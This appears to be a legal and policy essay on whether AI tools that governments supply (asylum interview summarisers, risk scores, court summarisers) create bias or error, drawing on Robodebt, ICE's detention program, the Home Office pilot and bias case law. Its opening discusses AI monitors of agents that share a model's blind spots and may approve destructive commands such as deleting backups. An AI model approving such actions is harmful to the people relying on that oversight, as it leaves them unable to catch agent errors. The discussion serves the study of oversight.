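A monitor can share a model's blind spots without being partial to that model. If it can't detect that a certain command deletes backups, it will approve the command from a Claude model, a GPT model or a human programmer. This is a serious defect, but the monitor treats everyone the same. Courts make the same distinction for people. A judge who misunderstands accounting may be wrong in every fraud case without being biased in any of them, and the remedy is an appeal. A workable way to separate the two faults is to change only the author of an action and see whether the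 verdict changes. A change suggests something like bias, whereas a wrong verdict that stays the same is an error.

Auditing rules address the problem of shared errors better than the law of bias does, because they treat self-review as a threat even when no money is involved. A related model that checks a Claude model is in much the same position as an auditor inspecting software they built.

The developer has a motive because it gains from selling the agent, and the bias test applies to it directly. A fair-minded observer who knew that a developer had tested its monitor only on fixed examples might reasonably fear that the developer had accepted a flattering result, even if it had followed the usual method.

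The two kinds of fault also need different remedies. If a judge owns shares in a litigant, reassigning the case to a colleague without shares solves the problem. Replacing a Claude monitor with a GPT monitor similarly removes any favouritism towards Claude, but the many errors that both models make remain. To find those errors, someone has to check a sample of the actions the monitor approved against evidence that doesn't come from a similar model, such as the results of running the code, the state of the system afterwards, or the judgment of a person who knows the system well.

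## Can a government supply the AI that helps decide its own cases?

The rule against bias covers asylum caseworkers, tribunal members and judges, but not a developer's monitor. If one of these decision-makers relies on AI that a party to the case supplied, the other party can ask a court to set the decision aside. In disputes over visas, benefits and taxes, the government is one of the parties, and governments mostly buy their AI.

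### How a purchase becomes a policy

An American agency that makes a rule usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and explain its choices. Its software purchases follow different rules, which are mostly about price and fair competition between suppliers. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that agencies make policy through these purchases without giving the public a say. A machine-learning system can replace judgments officials used to make case by case, so the people who design it decide questions such as which kind of mistake is worse. Agencies often leave those decisions to the supplier.

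Suppose a department buys software to summarise asylum interviews. Its specification asks for the main events and any inconsistencies, because caseworkers need to test each account. A claimant's lawyer would have asked for the supporting details too. The department then has caseworkers mark trial summaries to measure the software's success. They notice a missing inconsistency when they write a refusal letter, but a missing supporting detail causes them no trouble. The supplier therefore hears mainly about missed inconsistencies and adjusts the software to catch them. The finished version picks up 90% of inconsistencies and 60% of supporting details. If an interview contains ten of each, the summary includes nine points against the claimant and six in their favour.

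The department's data can also bias the tool against claimants. If its refusal letters give longer reasons than its letters granting asylum, a tool trained on old letters will learn from more examples of doubt than of belief. Updates can also change the tool after the department has tested it. Nobody in this example wanted to hurt claimants, and the department got the tool it asked for.

A single update can affect thousands of decisions. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains migrants, used a program that rated each person's risk of absconding or causing harm and then recommended detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the program in 2017 so that it never recommended release. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, which later sued, ICE's New York office had released about 47% of the people it rated low-risk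 until mid-2017 and about 3% afterwards. Officers could overrule the program both before and after the change. A new administration also wanted more detention, so the update may not have been the only cause of the drop.

### What the asylum pilot measured

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) points out that the Home Office's summariser writes new text instead of retrieving passages from the interview. The Home Office evaluated its pilot using caseworkers' logs, surveys and interviews, and checks of a sample of decisions. It gathered nothing from claimants or their lawyers.

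In the pilot's main result, caseworkers spent 23 minutes, or 32%, less time reviewing a transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Ministers say that caseworkers must still read all the evidence. They could do so and still save time, because caseworkers often return to a transcript to refresh their memory, and some said they could use the summary instead. But some of the saving could also have come from skimming. The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence might have had to search 50 pages to check it.

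The department also compared decisions made with and without the tool and found no difference in quality. However, specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries that were faulty, and caseworkers decided those claims in the usual way. The comparison therefore can't show what happens when a caseworker relies on a faulty summary.

This matters more now that the tool is in general use. In April 2026, a parliamentary question asked how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. The Home Office minister described regular checks on interviews and decisions, and said officials were setting out a way to collect feedback, but didn't mention specialists checking each summary before it reached caseworkers. If the tool is no more accurate than it was in the pilot, caseworkers will receive about 90 summaries in every 1,000 that would have been rejected in the pilot.

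The pilot was also too small to settle whether the tool affected who got asylum. The department found no significant difference for the most common nationality and acknowledged that it couldn't test the rest properly. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. If about half the claims in each group had failed, a gap of ten percentage points could easily have been chance. Open Rights Group adds that nobody outside the department knows whether the errors cluster by nationality or language, and that nothing guarantees that officials won't alter the prompts from case to case. There is no evidence that they have. The department recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout and evaluating it again on a larger scale afterwards.

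### An agency that calculated its own claims

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no AI, but the agency that claimed the money had also designed the calculation behind the claim.

Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch between benefit and tax records as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, the agency told people to explain the mismatch themselves. If they didn't, it often spread their annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The tax office recorded $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the agency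 would calculate an overpayment of $200 a fortnight and demand $2,600 that the person didn't owe.

People often needed payslips from years earlier to prove the agency wrong. The government had counted the expected savings in its budget, which gave it an interest much like the village's in *Ward*.

People could appeal to an independent tribunal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The agency didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where the decisions would have been public, and it kept using the method against other people. The government did not concede until November 2019, when it told the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. It had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission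 concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt shows the risk of relying on appeals to control a department's software. Carney was independent and got the law right, but his rulings corrected individual debts without changing how the department calculated them.

### Who controls the courts' computers

Judges could lose some of their independence by relying on software, even if nobody tells them how to rule. Sharp warned that a model bought by the executive may reflect the executive's priorities, and calls the wider danger "system capture". Courts could come to depend on a few commercial systems that judges can't inspect and that suppliers update without telling them. Sharp expects this to happen gradually, as courts standardise prompts and summaries, then risk scores, and eventually decisions.

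Sharp also worries about how governments measure success. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as in 2019. A ministry under that pressure will favour tools that finish cases faster. Yet Sharp thinks it would be irresponsible for courts with so little money not to use AI.

The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice* (2025) promises to protect judges' independence. It also says the ministry should build or buy a tool once and use it many times. This saves money, but the ministry runs prisons and probation as well as supporting the courts. When a prisoner sues the ministry over conditions in a cell, the judge may use Copilot to summarise the papers, under a licence that one of the ministry's own offices bought.

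Judges' councils elsewhere in Europe object to ministries having this much control. Their European network reported complaints that the executive controls funding for digital projects and so leaves judges out of the design (ENCJ, 2026). Some councils feared that the executive could get access to judicial data, and several countries had proposed moving servers from the judiciary to new state bodies. In Portugal, the vice-president of the Superior Council of the Judiciary called it "constitutionally illegitimate" for the government to dominate the courts' computer system through an institute that the Ministry of Justice supervises.

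The Portuguese objection was about computers in general, but AI is reaching courts the same way. CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026), a survey by an advisory council of European judges, describes who designs these tools in each country. According to Portugal's answer, the ministry and its technology institute coordinate much of the work and consult judges project by project. Albanian courts had no AI tools in early 2026, but the prime minister had offered judges AI legal assistants without any reported consultation. According to Albania's answer, state technology agencies or contractors are expected to design any such tool.

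Romania has given its judges more control. Their council runs two of the courts' three AI systems, and the ministry runs the third. Judges checked the training material for the system that summarises the parties' submissions, and court staff may use its summaries only for the introductory part of a judgment. Portugal's Supreme Court commissioned its own system for searching and anonymising decisions. Governments can therefore pay for court AI without designing it.

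### Whether it is enough that a human decides

Defenders of government supply can point out that the executive has always paid for courts. In *Valente*, the Supreme Court of Canada found a court independent even though the attorney general ran it. Judges work in government buildings and on government laptops, and few people think this makes them favour the government.

A government can reasonably supply a court's word processors, because they show the same text whichever side it helps. An AI summariser leaves things out, and deciding what to leave out is much closer to the judge's own work. Even *Valente* left it to judges to decide who hears which case. If judges must control that, they should probably also control which facts they read first.

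The other defence is that a human still makes the decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says AI will support judicial decisions in England and Wales without replacing them, and promises robust testing. Vos (2026), who heads civil justice there, expects judges and lawyers to use AI in every aspect of their work, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*.

Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, argues that by the time the human decides, the AI has already framed the case. A summariser has to choose which events matter, how to paraphrase each side and what to put first. The reader starts from those choices and finds them hard to set aside. If the summaries are usually good, a busy decision-maker also has less and less reason to work through the file independently, and gradually goes from making the decision to revising one the AI has shaped.

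Meliniotis would therefore let AI correct typing and arithmetic, and at most help express conclusions the decision-maker has already reached. It could not summarise submissions, identify issues or weigh evidence. This would rule out Romania's summariser and the way Judge McNall used Copilot in the HMRC case.

One difficulty with so strict a rule is that judges have long read summaries by clerks and junior lawyers, which also frame the case. But a judge can question a clerk and stop using one whose work is slanted, and a clerk doesn't work for either party. Meliniotis was writing about private construction disputes, in which neither side supplies the AI, and the argument is stronger when one side does.

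The evidence is mixed on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily. In a 2012 review of research, mostly on medical decisions, Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from a computer made wrong decisions 26% more likely than no advice did. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them on civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. In one experiment, however, people were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, so replacing the software with a human adviser wouldn't have solved that problem.

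In its pilot, the Home Office asked caseworkers whether the summary had influenced their decisions. None of the 11 interviewed after the second phase thought it had, but that is a small sample, and people are bad at reporting influences they didn't notice. A better test would be to give caseworkers some summaries with deliberate omissions and count how often they found the missing facts in the transcript.

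Ben Green (2022) studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. Human review can still be useful. A tribunal member who reads the whole file before opening the summary forms a view without its influence, and can then use the summary to catch something they missed. Reading in that order takes longer, so a ministry that measures success in minutes saved has little reason to require it.

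### The limits so far

Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced Carney's old tribunal in 2024, reviews decisions by federal departments. Its president, Justice Emilios Kyrou (2026), set out the rules for its non-judicial members in a speech in June. Members may not use generative AI to get guidance on the outcome of a case, write any part of their reasons or get feedback on reasons they have written. They may not enter any tribunal information into a generative AI application, so a member can't upload a file to get a summary. They may use AI for general research if they verify the results.

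These rules are close to what Meliniotis wants and in one respect stricter, since they don't allow AI to polish finished reasons. But they bind members, not departments, so a department could still use AI to prepare the documents it sends to the tribunal. Kyrou also warns that ordinary research tools may contain undisclosed AI, so a member could break the rules without knowing it.

Most European courts are moving in the other direction. The *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, lists 176 digital tools for courts and lawyers, many of which use AI. CEPEJ classes 33 of the 51 tools it added in 2025 as decision support, a category that includes summarising. It found no country with a systematic way to collect data on their effects. AI reportedly speeds up legal work, but there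 is so far no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also classifies AI that helps officials examine asylum claims as high-risk. Public bodies will have to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights before using them, and the people overseeing the systems must be able to guard against automation bias. These duties were due to start in mid-2026, but CEPEJ reported in June that the EU had postponed them to December 2027, subject to publication of the amendment.

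The Act also has an exemption that could apply to summarisers. A supplier may treat its tool as not high-risk if the tool only does preparatory work for an assessment and poses no significant risk. The supplier makes the initial judgement about whether its tool qualifies. If Meliniotis's argument about framing is right, summarising evidence may be more than preparatory work. The Act does not bind the United Kingdom, where the Home Office's tool is already in use.

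### A department's summariser in an immigration tribunal

Suppose a woman appeals to an Australian immigration tribunal after a department has refused her refugee status. The department, which is the respondent, bought and tuned the summariser from the earlier example and now supplies it to the tribunal. The tribunal member reads a two-page summary, which the woman never sees, before opening the 300-page file.

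Under the first *Ebner* step, she has to identify what might lead the member to decide the case on something other than its merits. She can point to the department's control of the summary. The member needs no personal interest in the result, because information that a judge learns outside the hearing can be enough. This summary is one side's account of the evidence, and the other side can't answer it.

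The connection at the second step is that a summary with nine points against her and six in her favour may lead the member to look in the file for confirmation of the nine. She can't prove those numbers without seeing the summary, but she doesn't have to prove that it was slanted. It should be enough to explain how the department's choices might affect what the member notices. *CNY17*, the refugee case in which officials sent a reviewing body damaging and irrelevant material, would help her because the High Court of Australia found apprehended bias without finding that the reviewer was actually prejudiced. In her case, the department has influenced the member by leaving material out, which is harder to detect than putting it in.

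A fair-minded observer judging whether the fear is reasonable would know that the member has the full file and experience weighing evidence. The observer would also know that the respondent wrote the tool's instructions and that the applicant had no chance to correct the result. Her objection would probably succeed.

The answer changes if the tribunal bought and tuned the tool without the department's involvement. Government money would still have paid for the tool, but it also paid for the court in *Valente*. If a different ministry had supplied the tool, the objection would be weaker than if the respondent had supplied it, but it could still succeed, particularly if both ministries were working towards the same target for removals.

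Control over updates matters as much as the original design. Suppose a neutral company tuned the tool, but the department can change its prompts at any time. After losing a run of appeals, the department could tell the tool to give more space to inconsistencies. A person challenging the tool wouldn't need to show that the department had done so. In *Findlay*, an officer tied to the prosecution had the power to dissolve the court-martial, and this counted against the court-martial although he never used it. If the tribunal tests each version and nobody can change it without the tribunal's consent, this objection largely disappears, but any slant from the original tuning remains.

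The answer depends most on whether the applicant can see the summary. Parties routinely give judges their own summaries of the evidence, and nobody calls this bias, because the judge knows who wrote them and the other side can reply. If the tribunal labels the summary as the department's and gives the applicant a real chance to respond, the summary becomes an ordinary submission, and the same nine points and six points may then be lawful.

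Mailing applicants a copy of the summary doesn't give them a real chance to check it, because many have no lawyer and can't read the language it is written in. The American Arbitration Association already asks parties in some construction cases to confirm that an AI summary of their submissions is accurate. Meliniotis doubts that opposing parties will often agree on a summary, and expects the pressure for speed to gradually weaken the safeguard. An applicant can also see only her own summary, so she may notice that a medical report is missing, but not that the tool omits medical reports in a third of all cases. Someone would have to check a sample of files to find that out.

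| Facts | Would the objection succeed in Australia? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Department tunes and controls the tool; applicant can't see the summary | Probably | The respondent privately shapes what the member reads first |
| Neutral company tunes it, but the department can change the prompts | Probably | The respondent could adjust the tool after losing cases |
| Department tunes it, but the tribunal tests and fixes each version | Uncertain | Depends on how well the tests would reveal a slant |
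| Tribunal tunes and controls it; department only pays | Probably not | Paying for a court's equipment doesn't control its contents |
| Department's summary, labelled as such, with time and help to reply | Probably not | It works like any other submission |
| Department's summary, which the applicant sees only after the decision | Probably | She could not correct it when it mattered |

Canada's test is harder to meet, so an applicant there might need evidence that the summaries were actually slanted. A clear statute could also require a tribunal to use the department's tool despite the rule against bias.

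The Home Office's current use of its summariser is different because the tool helps the department's own caseworkers. They already work for one side, so a tool from their employer adds little to any appearance of bias. A claimant would do better to argue that the caseworker overlooked evidence or followed an unfair procedure.

### Whether any court has ruled on this

No court appears to have decided whether a judge or tribunal member looks biased when using AI that one party supplied. Kyrou knows of no Australian judge or tribunal member who has been criticised for using AI to decide a case. But courts have ruled on several related disputes.

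Wisconsin's corrections department gave the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program. In *State v Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld his sentence, but said that judges must receive written warnings about the program's limits and must not let the score determine the sentence. Loomis didn't argue that the state had slanted the program against defendants, but the ruling suggests that some courts will accept a tool the government bought if a judge makes the final decision, even when the defendant can't examine how it works.

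In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found that a judge's own use of ChatGPT did not breach due process because the judge had reached a decision before consulting it. Meliniotis makes roughly the same distinction. That same year, Portugal's Constitutional Court discussed the software that assigns cases to judges and, according to the CCJE survey, stressed the need for control over how such algorithms work in practice.

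Two cases concern what the government must do with its own tools. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England held that South Wales Police had broken equality law by using facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's commercial secrecy as an excuse. In the same year, a federal judge in New York ordered ICE to stop denying release to nearly everyone it arrested, because the law required it to consider each person individually. Neither ruling depended on apprehended bias, so a challenge to a government summariser may well succeed on other grounds before a court decides that question.

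EIN, an immigration law service, reports on a legal opinion that the Home Office's AI tools may breach its duties on procedural fairness, data protection and equality. The lawyers who wrote the opinion think asylum applicants could use it to challenge decisions.

To challenge the use of AI in their cases, applicants have to know about it. According to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, the Home Office doesn't tell applicants when it has used AI on their interviews. This delays challenges but may make them more disruptive, because people can't waive an objection to a tool they have never heard of. If a court finds such a tool unlawful, many earlier decisions could be open to challenge, although time limits on appeals would protect some of them.
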